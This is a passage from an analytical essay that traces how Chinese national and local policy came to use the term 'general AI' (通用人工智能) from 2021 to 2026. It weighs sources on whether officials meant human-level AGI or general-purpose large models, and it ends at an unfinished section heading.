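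The phrase "more general AI" gives a direction without an endpoint, so the guide does not quite make general AI an aim under its usual name. The Wuhan announcement of May 2021 did use that name for an aim, but it was for a joint project and committed only the three partners. The earliest government policy documents that can be shown to adopt 通用人工智能 as an aim date from spring 2023, when the Politburo called for its development and Beijing's city government followed with its own measures.

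## When did national leaders and local governments take up the term?

The Politburo held one of its regular meetings on the economy on 28 April 2023, chaired by Xi Jinping. Xinhua's readout that day had one sentence on AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. The leaders told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an ecosystem for innovation and attach importance to preventing risks. No earlier Politburo statement had included the term, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*.

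Heide notes that the instruction came from senior figures in the party, the state and the army. That meant any ministry or province that wanted to write about general AI could now cite it.

The Politburo's April 2023 sentence on general AI was mild, and less definite than its instruction on charging stations. Irene and Westgarth translate the whole passage, which is about building a modern industrial system, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*. Just before mentioning general AI, the leaders told officials to "consolidate and expand" China's advantages in new energy vehicles and to "accelerate" the construction of charging stations. They told officials only to "attach importance to" (重视) general AI, and used the same verb for preventing risks. They set no target or date for general AI and made no ministry responsible for it.

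Officials had used the term before, as Irene and Westgarth also show. In 2019 the newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an opinion article on who would be criminally responsible for the acts of "AGI robots". The city of Beijing began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021, and in 2022 a district of Hangzhou praised a local entrepreneur who dreamed of changing the world with AGI. They conclude from these examples that Chinese officials had "embraced it wholesale". This is too strong, because the examples are an opinion article, a property project and local publicity, none of which directed other officials to do anything.

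The Jamestown Foundation's history of AGI in Chinese policy leaves out the Politburo's April 2023 readout, even though the readout is the best evidence for the article's own view that the leadership cared about AGI. The article goes from Xi's study session of October 2018 to his next one on AI in April 2025, with the local programmes of 2023 in between. The omission also makes enthusiasm for AGI appear to move up from "local pilots" to national directives in 2024 and 2025, when in fact the Politburo had called for general AI before any of the provincial programmes that the article describes.

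### The city of Beijing's plan, measures and partners

Beijing's city government may have used the term before the Politburo did. In April 2023 it invited comments on a draft AI plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*. One of the draft's goals for 2025 was 通用人工智能雏形显现, meaning that an early form of general AI should have appeared. The city's high-technology plan of August 2021 had not used the term.

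The draft's exact release date is unclear, so it could have come out just before or just after the Politburo meeting. Officials seem to have written it before the meeting. They cited the 2022 party congress and the national policy on "new generation" AI, but not the Politburo's new instruction, which they would have had good reason to mention. The draft also has 16 main tasks, which would have taken more than a day or two to write.

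This goal was bolder than anything in the Politburo's sentence because it had a date. However, the document did not say what an AI system would have to do to count as an early form of general AI, although it set numerical targets for other goals. The city's core AI industry was to reach 300 billion yuan, and five to ten more start-ups were to become "unicorns", private companies worth over a billion dollars. The general AI goal appeared in a paragraph on frontier research, next to large models for language, vision and mixed media.

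The city then issued a separate set of measures on 23 May to promote the "innovation and development" of general AI, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that officials announced the measures and the final version of the plan on 30 May, at the closing ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference.

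In the opening paragraph of the English version, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) promises to promote the AGI sector by, among other things, "creating a suitable environment for innovation, and emphasizing risk prevention". These are the second and third parts of the Politburo's April sentence, in the same order. The draft plan had covered similar topics without this wording. The city therefore seems to have had its own interest in general AI first, and then to have borrowed the leadership's words once they were available.

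The first three of the 21 measures concern computing power. The city would buy capacity from cloud companies, build new public computing centres and manage the supply through one platform. The next three concern data, including large collections of Chinese text for training models and a crowdsourcing service through which specialists would label data. Heide, who worked from the Chinese documents, adds that the city also looked to neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei for computing power and recruited nine "data partners", including its own big data centre.

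Five measures cover models and the technology around them. Four are about large models of the kind behind ChatGPT: more efficient training, tools for cleaning data, platforms for evaluating models, and software for AI chips. The fifth, measure 11, is about "new paths" to general AI and calls for basic theory and work on general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that learns through a body, such as a robot's) and brain-inspired intelligence. Of the city's 21 measures, this one comes closest to the research aims of people who want human-level machines.

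The next six measures deal with uses of AI in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. The last four deal with supervision. In these, the city offered to help companies pass the security assessments that regulators required, and asked for better protection of networks and personal data. Heide also notes that models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the ability to sway public opinion on a large scale, would have to undergo a security assessment, and that the city wanted research on aligning AI with human intentions, a central problem for people who worry about very capable AI. Most of the other safety provisions could apply equally to an ordinary internet service.

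A partnership programme, also from May, shows that the city's most immediate goal was commercial applications of large language models. The programme has general AI in its name, but its yearly target was more than ten such applications. One planned use, according to the newspaper Nanhai Today (2023), was to help the city handle complaints to its 12345 telephone hotline. Three city agencies named 39 first partners to supply computing power, large models, data, applications or investment, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. Alibaba's cloud business was one of two computing partners, and Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360 were among the partners for large models.

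Heide concluded within weeks that these documents and the readout represented "a clear policy shift" towards the technology that Western companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing. The city of Beijing's record supports this well. Its planners went in under two years from not mentioning general AI to giving it a target date, 21 measures and 39 partners. At the national level, though, Heide's only evidence was one sentence. He was more careful at the start of his analysis, where he wrote only that the old lack of interest "appears to be changing".

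The city was certainly adopting the method of DeepMind and OpenAI, which was to train very large models on a great deal of data and computing power. Whether it was also adopting their goal of AGI depends on what officials meant by general AI. The city's own translation of the measures' title uses "Artificial General Intelligence", whereas CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" for the same words.

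### Anhui, Guangdong, Shenzhen and Inner Mongolia

The next detailed programme came from Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai. Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) reports that the provincial government presented a three-year action plan for general AI on 19 October 2023, with a target of 14,000 petaflops of computing power by 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If officials in Anhui and Wuhan measured computing power the same way, the target is 140 times the capacity of the computing centre that opened in Wuhan in 2021 as part of the general AI platform there.

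*安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), Anhui's plan as reproduced by the Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau, describes computing power as the precondition, data as the foundation and models as the core. It also claims a "first-mover advantage" in large models for cognitive intelligence, probably referring to iFlytek, a speech technology company in the provincial capital that had launched such a model that year. A province with a strong local company in a field has a good reason to write a plan for that field, whatever its officials think about AGI.

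Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, also announced an initiative for general AI, according to ChinaTalk's dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The believer says that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong all pooled computing power and data for research on large models, and that officials discussed routes beyond language models, including brain-inspired AI and models that reason about cause and effect. The sceptic grants that these were the first policies specifically about general-purpose AI, but says their details mostly concern health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Beijing's measures support the sceptic's description of the balance, since six of the 21 are about uses and one is about new paths.

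Shenzhen is a weaker case. In May 2023 it released an action plan for 2023 and 2024. Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, describes this plan and the other two cities' policies as a response to the rapid development of AGI. But the plan's title, as given in the law firm Merits & Tree's digest for that month, mentions "high-quality development" and "high-level application" of AI and does not include the word "general". Journalists in 2023 readily linked any new AI policy to AGI, so a news report that a city was backing AGI is poor evidence that its officials had chosen the term.

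In December 2023 the city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia hosted the "Tongzhi Cup", a competition for innovative applications of general AI that drew more than 120 companies, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Organisers also launched a centre for integrating general AI with industry. Inner Mongolia is one of eight national hubs for data centres, and Ulanqab had already attracted investment from Apple and Huawei. The region benefits when interest in AI increases demand for its data centres.

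Anhui held a similar competition in Wuhu a few days later, with more than 300 teams from around the country. Winners could get financing and publicity, and some projects could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved to Anhui. The relocation requirement suggests that attracting companies mattered to the province at least as much as the research did.

In 2023, other provinces quickly followed Beijing in using the term AGI, a new name for something officials wanted to host. Jamestown presents these events as the provinces following Beijing's lead towards AGI itself, but it is harder to show that they adopted a shared research goal. Both competitions were for applications, and provinces competed in much the same way for other promising industries.

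### The industry ministry's call for bids

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology left general AI out of its three-year plan in 2017. Its *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), dated 28 August, used the term as a heading. The ministry published the notice on 13 September, according to Huanqiu. The notice invited companies, universities and institutes to bid for tasks in four "future industries": the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI.

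The ChinaTalk sceptic mocks this grouping ("Yes, the Metaverse") and takes it as a sign of how the bureaucracy understood the Politburo. The grouping shows that the ministry regarded general AI as one of several emerging markets, and not the most demanding one. Humanoid robots got 19 tasks, general AI 12, the metaverse 11 and brain-computer interfaces 10. It is less clear that the ministry was responding to the Politburo. The notice cites Xi's instructions on this type of open competition but does not mention the April meeting, so the only evidence for a connection is the timing and the shared term.

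The general AI tasks came with numerical targets for 2025:

| Task | Main targets |
|---|---|
| Training chip | At least 500 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision; at least 128 gigabytes of memory |
| Computing cluster | At least 1,024 chips; more than 500 petaflops in total |
| Data | 10 terabytes of text, 100 million pairs of images and text, 100 terabytes of audio and video |
| Language model | Excellent results on more than 30 benchmarks with few or no examples |
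| Speech model | More than 20 languages; at least 10 kinds of speech task |
| Vision model | More than 100 billion parameters; more than 30 basic visual tasks |
| Multimodal model | A trillion parameters; at least 15 tasks without examples |

Another task was to develop software to control AI risks such as poisoned training data and harmful output. The last four tasks on the ministry's general AI list were applications in manufacturing, public services, scientific research and information security. None of the 12 tasks was to build a system that matches people in every area.

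The cluster has become the best-known detail. ChinaTalk's sceptic describes it as a data centre with "just 1,024 GPUs" (the processors that train most AI models) and calls it a rounding error beside American clusters. The ministry set 1,024 as a minimum, so a bidder could have offered more, but the other targets suggest that officials had roughly that size in mind. A cluster of 1,024 chips that each just met the chip target would deliver 512 petaflops, almost exactly the total the ministry asked for. Anhui alone was planning for 28 times as much computing power, though spread over the whole province. Officials who expected to reach AGI through scale alone would have set a higher benchmark for 2025.

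The ministry offered no sum of money in the notice, although the sceptic also calls it a "funding round". It asked the provinces and state companies that recommended bidders to support them with policies, funds and resources. The process was closer to a contest than to a research programme. The ministry would shortlist about five bidders in each direction, give them up to two years, have outside specialists test the results and then name no more than about three winners.

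These targets also bear on one explanation for why the plans of 2017 and 2018 said so little, which was that nobody could measure progress towards general AI. In 2023 the ministry measured it by counting how many benchmarks or visual tasks a single model could handle. This was possible because officials had something definite to call general AI once large models appeared. The measure is modest. By the same standard, the robots in the next list were more general, because the model controlling a humanoid robot had to handle at least 100 types of task.

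### ChatGPT, chip controls and lobbying

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, five months before the Politburo meeting. Of the proposed causes of the change in 2023, this release is the best supported by evidence. On 13 February 2023, ten weeks before the meeting, Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau published a white paper on the local AI industry and pledged to help leading companies build large models to match ChatGPT, according to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023). China Daily's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023) gives the Chinese verb as 对标, which means to take something as the standard to measure up to, so officials were already using ChatGPT as a standard for policy.

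The evidence that the Politburo itself had chatbots in mind is circumstantial. Its call to prevent risks came 17 days after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Cao (2023) reports in *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* that the public could comment on the 21 articles until 10 May, so the consultation was still open when the leaders met. They were very probably thinking of chatbots when they paired general AI with risk, but the published sentence does not mention ChatGPT, and the link comes from journalists and analysts.

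Press reports linked Beijing's measures to ChatGPT and the competition over chatbots. The state-run Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) placed the city's plan "amid an intense global competition over AI chatbots". Nanhai Today opened its report on the partnership programme with ChatGPT's success, and added that Chinese models still trailed GPT-4 in understanding, knowledge and the completeness of their answers. City officials explained why they had drafted the plan in the Beijing Municipal Government's *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*. They cited the national policy on new-generation AI, the city's two national AI zones and its role as an international science centre, but did not mention ChatGPT, American export controls or requests from scientists. Notes of this kind usually give formal reasons, so the omission is only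 weak evidence that these three factors did not influence the plan.

Anhui's planners explained their reasons a little more. They wanted to seize a "historic opportunity" because the development of general AI was accelerating, and to take the commanding heights before others did. Their wording was stock, but they did cite progress in the technology, and in 2023 the obvious progress was in large language models.

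ChatGPT probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction. Shanghai's planners had already predicted in 2021 that algorithms might soon approach general intelligence, and the science ministry had invited research "directed towards more general AI" in August 2022. After ChatGPT, an idea from a small grant programme for young scientists reached the Politburo within nine months. This also fits Tan Tieniu's 2018 argument to legislators that general AI was the right goal but too distant to plan for, since officials adopted the term once it looked less distant.

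The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, about six months before the Politburo meeting. On timing alone, the controls are as good an explanation as ChatGPT. Heide sees a connection, though not quite a causal one. The city of Beijing had described the need for computing power as "urgent" (紧迫), which he reads as a clear signal that the controls were hampering Chinese industrial policy. Nanhai Today likewise reported that the city would reserve a block of computing capacity for the urgent needs of teams training large models and start-ups adapting them. Heide's explanation for this urgency is incomplete, since demand for chips was also soaring after ChatGPT.

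The city's draft plan offers firmer evidence of concern about foreign suppliers. It described some core technologies as "under others' control" (受制于人) and called for computing chips and other "chokepoints" to be largely independent by 2025. It encouraged companies building large models to try Chinese chips, and called for a generative model made entirely with Chinese hardware and software. The plan did not name the United States, but most readers would have understood the reference.

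This concern explains much of what the programmes contain, such as the pooled computing power and the domestic chips, but not why officials started to write about general AI. Officials had worried about chips since at least the 2017 plan without making general AI a goal. The controls also made general AI more expensive to pursue, which was, if anything, a reason to aim lower.

There is a little evidence of lobbying by researchers. Song-Chun Zhu, the founder of BIGAI, appealed for a national general AI programme in March 2023, a month before the Politburo meeting. No document connects the two events, and the Politburo's mild sentence fell far short of what Zhu had requested.

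The city's documents contain a clearer trace of Zhu's vocabulary. In the draft plan, the city promises to "continue" supporting new research institutions that focus on 通用智能体 (general intelligent agents). BIGAI, which the city sponsored, uses the same phrase for its own mission. Measure 11 then lists general intelligent agents first among the new paths to general AI. Someone at BIGAI may have supplied the wording, or officials may have taken it from the institute's publications.

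Zhu's campaign probably did not cause the wider change. He distrusted the data-driven approach behind language models, and if he had persuaded the city's officials to adopt general AI, they would probably not have given ten of their 21 measures to computing power, data and large models, and only one to new paths. Companies with such models to sell, including Baidu and Alibaba, had more to gain from the policies of 2023. They became official partners within weeks of the Politburo meeting, but no record has been found of what they asked the government for beforehand.

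## Did the term mean human-level AI or general-purpose AI?

In 2023 the city of Beijing supported both companies that sold large language models and an institute that wanted to build machines with human abilities, and it used the term "general AI" for both. National leaders used the same term that April. If they meant AGI, they were telling officials to take human-level machines seriously, but if they meant general-purpose AI, they were doing something closer to setting industrial policy for a new kind of software. Specialists in Chinese policy disagree, and CSET has published both interpretations.

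Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three properties. A system has breadth if it can do many kinds of task. It is human-like if it thinks somewhat as people do, and human-level if it does those tasks about as well as people. General-purpose AI needs only breadth, while AGI needs both breadth and human-level ability. Neither has to be human-like, since a machine might do most intellectual work as well as people do by quite different methods.

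The Chinese scholar Yan Hongxiu, in a paper on what the 通 ("general") in the term means, distinguishes two uses, one for systems that are not confined to a single field and one for systems that resemble human intelligence. Another Chinese scholar, Liu Yongmou, finds that technical writers have no consistent definition of general AI or agreed way to measure it, and advises policymakers to examine the competing accounts carefully.

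### The case that the two terms are equivalent

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. Hannas and Chang thought this should "put that issue to rest", because both countries were talking about "the same endgame".

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 强人工智能 (strong AI) followed by "AGI" in brackets, and used the full English term in the translated title. They clearly meant something far beyond a chatbot, because they worried that such a machine might have an autonomous consciousness that people could not control, and recommended strict limits on its underlying values. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, was a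 co-author.

Song-Chun Zhu's team gives another example. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to evaluate 通用人工智能, which their English title translates as "Artificial General Intelligence". They divided progress into five levels and wanted the test to generate unlimited tasks in a simulated physical and social world.

The claim has two weaknesses. Hannas and Chang gave no count in the interview and did not explain how they had chosen the documents. Also, "AGI" in brackets is good evidence of what a document's author meant, but the letters do not appear in the official texts in dispute: the 2017 plan's line on general AI, the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, and the passage that *People's Daily* published to explain that sentence. Their absence proves little, because formal Chinese documents may avoid foreign abbreviations for reasons of style, but it does mean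 the strongest evidence comes from other kinds of text.

Company heads who plainly want human-level AI often use the English abbreviation "AGI" even when speaking Chinese. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, calling AGI "our destination" in 2024. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and expected AI to improve itself after reaching that level. Chan treats Wu's "AGI" and 通用人工智能 as equivalent, but the Chinese sentence Chan quotes contains only "AGI".

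The other weakness is that two terms can be interchangeable without meaning human-level AI, because people can use "AGI" loosely too. A Chinese article, *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, discusses when AGI might arrive and whether current machine learning can produce it. It then recommends developing "data-centre AGI" and specialised AI side by side, which sounds more like a family of large models than a hypothetical human-level machine. If Chinese writers use both terms in both ways, Hannas and Chang could be right that the terms are interchangeable but wrong that the ultimate goal is human-level AI.

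### A translator's note from the same centre

CSET's own translators have given readers nearly the opposite advice. In January 2025, they translated Yuan's (2025) interview with Zhu in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In their first note, they explain that 通用人工智能 can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose artificial intelligence." They chose the second because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, whereas AGI implies AI that resembles human cognition. They referred readers to the 2022 study by Hannas and colleagues for a fuller discussion.

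The translators therefore cited Hannas and Chang in support of a reading that both reject in the interview with Kuo. This is most likely because the note uses Hannas and Chang's older definition of general AI, which did not require human-level ability.

The word "usually" in the note also allows for exceptions, which makes the note's claim easier to defend than a claim that the terms are interchangeable. But neither the note nor the interview provides a count, so choosing between them means weighing one group's experience of Chinese documents against another's.

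The translators' note supports the modest reading less than it might seem to, because the reason it gives is about whether AI is human-like. A Chinese writer could want a machine that matched people at every intellectual task but worked nothing like a brain. The translators would have to call that machine "general purpose AI", although it would be AGI by the usual definition.

Zhu is also a poor example of the usage they describe. He told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself in a situation, and act on its own values rather than passively follow data. He described the second ability with a Chinese expression for someone who sees what needs doing without being told. He based his test on standards for the development of human infants, and he wanted general AI to have the same range of expression as people. The English translation uses "general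 purpose AI" for this, a term many readers would take to mean something like ChatGPT.

In the same interview, though, Zhu complained of a common misconception that general AI is just big data, big computing power and large models. His complaint implies that many people in China were using the term that way.

### The case for general-purpose AI

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue says that 通用人工智能 can mean something "more mundane" than AGI, and that the Politburo may mostly have had large language models in mind. The believer replies that everyone was talking about AGI in spring 2023, so leaders who used such a term at a major meeting must have discussed human-level machines. Neither can know, because the discussion was private.

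The sceptic also sets the standard for AGI too high, asking whether the term means AGI "in the sense of 'superintelligence'" and later whether it refers to AI that could outthink humans. AGI only has to match human ability, which superintelligence far exceeds, so the Politburo could have meant AGI even if it didn't mean superintelligence.

Chan relies more on the content of official documents. He finds that local policies on general AI "hardly" differ from policies on ordinary AI, with the same support for computing, data, models and applications. He would expect people who thought AGI was coming to plan for a radical transformation of society, but he finds no such plans in these policies. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures fit this description well, except for the one on new paths to general AI.

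He is less consistent about 2017. He translates the plan's phrase as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", but argues that the few policy texts that use the Chinese term seem to mean general-purpose AI. He may think the meaning changed between 2017 and 2023, or he may have used "AGI" for the 2017 phrase only because it is the familiar translation.

Chan also offers three signs that the government is not racing towards AGI. It has been cautious about importing Nvidia's H200 chips, it has not taken over companies' data centres to concentrate computing power, and it encourages companies to release their models openly. These are good reasons to doubt that there is a crash programme, but they are weaker evidence about what the term means, because a government could want human-level AI without being in a hurry.

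Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke make a related argument in The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders, they argue, have not made AGI a national priority or target, and may not even consider it desirable. The leaders instead want AI adopted across the economy, to help the country move away from growth based on low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not analyse the Chinese term, but their argument could hold even if 通用人工智能 always meant AGI, because one mild sentence from the Politburo does not amount to a target.

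All of these writers infer what officials meant from what officials did. That is reasonable, but large models make it harder, because a government that believed they would lead to AGI would buy the same chips and collect the same data as one that only wanted better office software. OpenAI, for example, sells large models as products and also regards them as its route to AGI.

Chinese usage from around the time of the Politburo meeting is more direct evidence. On 12 April 2023, sixteen days before the meeting, Zhang (2023) of Peking University wrote that general AI needed so much computing power and data that independent developers might give up on it. He wanted the state to build a shared platform and thought a country as large as China must have people making "general AI models". He was writing about systems that people were already building. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), researchers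 at a Guangdong institute, used the term in much the same way when they advised their province in *The Development of General Artificial Intelligence Based on ChatGPT*.

But some experts still used the term for human-level AI. According to a Tsinghua University text on large models, ChatGPT is a first light on the way to general AI, but "true" general AI (真正的通用人工智能) may be ten or even twenty years away. In the 2018 white paper on AI standards, "general AI" by itself meant human-level, self-aware machines, and Tan Tieniu treated general AI as a distant goal that year without adding "true". After ChatGPT appeared, writers who meant human-level AI had some reason to add a qualifier. The term's meaning may have begun to broaden earlier, since Wuhan's "general AI platform" of 2021 was mainly a service for industry.

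If the usual meaning did become looser, officials may have found the term easier to adopt in 2023 partly because it now promised less.

### What *People's Daily* wrote

After the Politburo meeting, *People's Daily* ran an article titled 重视通用人工智能发展, repeating the Politburo's phrase about attaching importance to developing general AI. Chan quotes the article's main passage in Chinese and English. The writer distinguished general AI from specialised AI, which uses a particular set of algorithms to complete particular tasks. Taken alone, that distinction supports the general-purpose reading, because it implies that general AI can do many tasks.

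The next sentence begins 通用人工智能又称强人工智能, or "general AI, also known as strong AI", and describes this AI as able to reason "like a person" (像人一样). ChinaTalk's sceptic summarises the article without mentioning strong AI. Chan quotes the sentence but still treats the article as support for the general-purpose reading.

The term "strong AI" is the best evidence that the passage refers to AGI. The 2018 white paper used both "strong AI" and "general AI" for AI that reaches the human level, and Gao Wen and his co-authors equated strong AI with AGI in a 2021 paper. According to ChinaTalk's believer, Gao's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which *People's Daily* printed in February 2025, described AI as moving from weak to strong. Given the 2021 paper, Gao very likely meant progress towards human-level machines.

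The two idioms that follow "like a person" are less ambitious. 举一反三 means to learn one thing and infer three others from it, and 触类旁通 means to understand one thing and so grasp similar ones. Both are everyday praise for a bright pupil. They describe a human-like ability to transfer knowledge between tasks, but not how well the machine performs. The writer did not claim that general AI matches people at most tasks, or at any particular one.

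The example in the passage is even more modest. In it, general AI can combine text, images and speech, and when given a new task, it can quickly "think of" related things it has done and use what it knows to solve the problem creatively. The writer put "think of" in quotation marks, apparently to avoid suggesting that the machine really thinks. Apart from the word "creatively", this is a fair popular description of a multimodal model, a large model that handles several kinds of data. OpenAI had announced one, GPT-4, that March.

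The sceptic's other piece of evidence, that the article placed general AI in its "early stages", is weak. The sceptic reasons that a technology in its early stages presumably exists in some form, which fits large models better than AGI. But Tan described general AI in nearly the same words in 2018, when nobody had anything like ChatGPT, so Chinese experts evidently use such phrases for research that has barely begun as well as for new products.

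The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) describes a *People's Daily* commentary of 26 June that is probably the same article. The commentary reportedly predicted that general AI would become an important force in a new industrial revolution and would benefit office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting. The problems it raised were a shortage of certain chips, intellectual property, privacy, online fraud and the ethics of using AI. That list leaves out unemployment and loss of control, at least one of which would probably have appeared if the commentary had been explaining human-level machines to party members. The Star's story, which came from the South China Morning Post, nonetheless uses "artificial general intelligence" when quoting the commentary and the Politburo, though elsewhere it often uses "artificial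 intelligence".

On balance, the article describes AI that is broad and somewhat human-like, and connects it to human-level AI only by giving "strong AI" as a synonym. The example is probably better evidence of what the writer meant by general AI than the synonym, which anyone could have taken from a textbook. The article's authority is also limited. If it is an op-ed, as ChinaTalk says, it ranks below the paper's editorials and "commentator" articles.

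### What *Economic Daily* wrote

The state-run *Economic Daily*, which explains the party's economic policy, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined general AI more briefly, as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation. Heide notes that the Chinese term can be translated into English in three ways, depending on context. He uses "general artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether the term meant human-level or general-purpose AI.

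*Economic Daily* did not compare the system with people. Learning capability was already standard in 2017, when the State Council's plan described AI that learned by itself. Autonomy is hardly more demanding, since the plan used "autonomous" for driverless vehicles and service robots. Creativity is vaguer, but by 2023 many people were willing to credit chatbots and image generators with it. Only "universality" could separate AGI from these systems, and only if it means that the system can do nearly everything a person can. It could equally mean that one model is useful in many industries.

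Another *Economic Daily* article, which People's Daily (2023) reprinted in shortened form that July, suggests that the newspaper did not firmly distinguish general AI from other AI. It cites the Politburo's instruction on general AI, then reports in the next sentence that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and other cities had issued policies for "the AI industry". The visible advice that follows concerns AI as a whole and includes more public money, better training, wider use in public services and "inclusive and prudent" regulation. Chan's remark that AI and AGI seem almost interchangeable in local policy also applies to this article in a central newspaper.

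### A test for any text

Because dictionary definitions can't establish what a particular official meant by general AI, it helps to examine the abilities a document attributes to general AI, the term it contrasts general AI with, and the tasks it funds or orders.

A description of abilities refers to AGI only if it includes a human level of performance across a broad range of tasks, such as "performs most intellectual work as well as a person." "Handles text and images" describes breadth, and "infers as people do" describes a human-like way of thinking.

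The term an author contrasts with general AI shows what the author thinks other AI lacks. If the contrast is with specialised AI, the missing quality is breadth. A contrast with weak AI suggests a more demanding idea, which often includes real thought or self-awareness. A contrast with superintelligence is the most informative, because it makes general AI the stage just below machines that surpass people.

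Funding is the hardest of the three to fake, because computing clusters are expensive. But money for large models is consistent with both human-level AI and general-purpose AI. Tasks that make sense mainly for human-level AI would be better evidence, such as testing one system across the whole range of human work, or finding ways to control a machine more capable than its operators.

| Text | Abilities | Contrast | Tasks | Likelier reading |
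|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* explanation, 2023 | Transfers knowledge to new tasks as people do | Specialised AI | Office work, drugs, remote sensing and weather, if it is the June commentary | General-purpose AI, with some doubt |
| *Economic Daily* definition, 2023 | Universal, autonomous, creative, able to learn | None in the definition | None in the definition | Unclear |
| Industry ministry's call for bids, 2023 | Good results on more than 30 language benchmarks | None; listed beside the metaverse and robots | Chips, data, large models, applications | General-purpose AI |
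| Zhu's interview with Yuan, 2025 | Unlimited tasks, some of which it finds for itself | AI that data drives passively | Human-like agents and simulated societies | AGI |

The test cannot settle every case. The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 mentions no abilities, contrast or funded tasks, so any reading of it depends on the surrounding documents, which mostly support the reading "general-purpose AI".

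Authors can also use one of the key words in an unrelated sense. Gao's 2025 article, which Laoyaoba reposted in Chinese, describes AI as having the typical features of a 通用技术, or "general-purpose technology". Economists use that phrase for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. A face-recognition system that does only one job could be part of such a technology, so the phrase doesn't show whether Gao wanted AGI.

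The contrast in *People's Daily* had changed by January 2026. On 9 January, the paper printed a dialogue about the dangers of superintelligence (超级人工智能) (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, opened by contrasting people's enthusiasm for general AI with their attitude to superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned against an arms race and called for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance. The introduction to the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), describes companies as racing towards "artificial general intelligence" and some as aiming beyond it. General AI almost has to mean AGI here. The dialogue was not a policy document, and Zeng specialises in AI safety, but it shows that the party's main newspaper printed the term in its stronger sense two months before the Five-Year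 Plan of March 2026.

### How the reading changes the dates

The choice between the readings matters most for three official uses of the term:

| Phrase | If it means AGI | If it means general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI" | The State Council listed human-level AI as a topic for mathematical research | It wanted data-driven methods that would work on more than one task |
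| 2023: "attach importance to developing general AI" | The Politburo endorsed work towards human-level AI | It endorsed large models a few months after ChatGPT |
| 2026: general AI in the Five-Year Plan | The highest-ranking government plan now includes human-level AI | The plan includes a technology already in wide use |

If the term meant AGI all along, the idea was in national policy from 2017, though only as a research topic, and reached the top leadership in 2023. That is close to the Jamestown Foundation's account, in which China held the ambition quietly before making it public. If the term always meant general-purpose AI, leaders noticed a new technology in 2023, and none of the three phrases shows that China adopted AGI as a goal.

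Both versions assume that the term kept one meaning for nine years, which is doubtful. The evidence for 2017 conflicts. Experts writing in 2018 used the term for human-level AI, but the State Council's 2017 plan places it with applied work on big data, and on one reading of the grammar the plan does not use the term at all. The evidence for 2023 is better and suggests that the term mainly meant large models. By early 2026 a stronger sense had appeared in *People's Daily*, and the heads of Chinese companies were talking openly about AGI.

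On this account, the Politburo's sentence changed the wording but was only a small step towards AGI as a policy goal. Any larger step came later, which makes the Five-Year Plan more important than the 2023 readout. General-purpose models were ordinary products in China by March 2026, so the plan's drafters probably meant AGI if they treated general AI as something nobody yet knew how to build, but probably didn't if they listed it with computing power and applications as one more thing to spread through the economy.

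## How firmly has national policy adopted the term since 2024?

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term general AI once, in an instruction for officials to explore "development paths" for it. The Politburo had told officials to attach importance to developing general AI nearly three years earlier. In between, the main national texts on AI and new industries used the term rarely or not at all, although some cities and research institutes continued to use it.

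### National texts from January 2024 to August 2025

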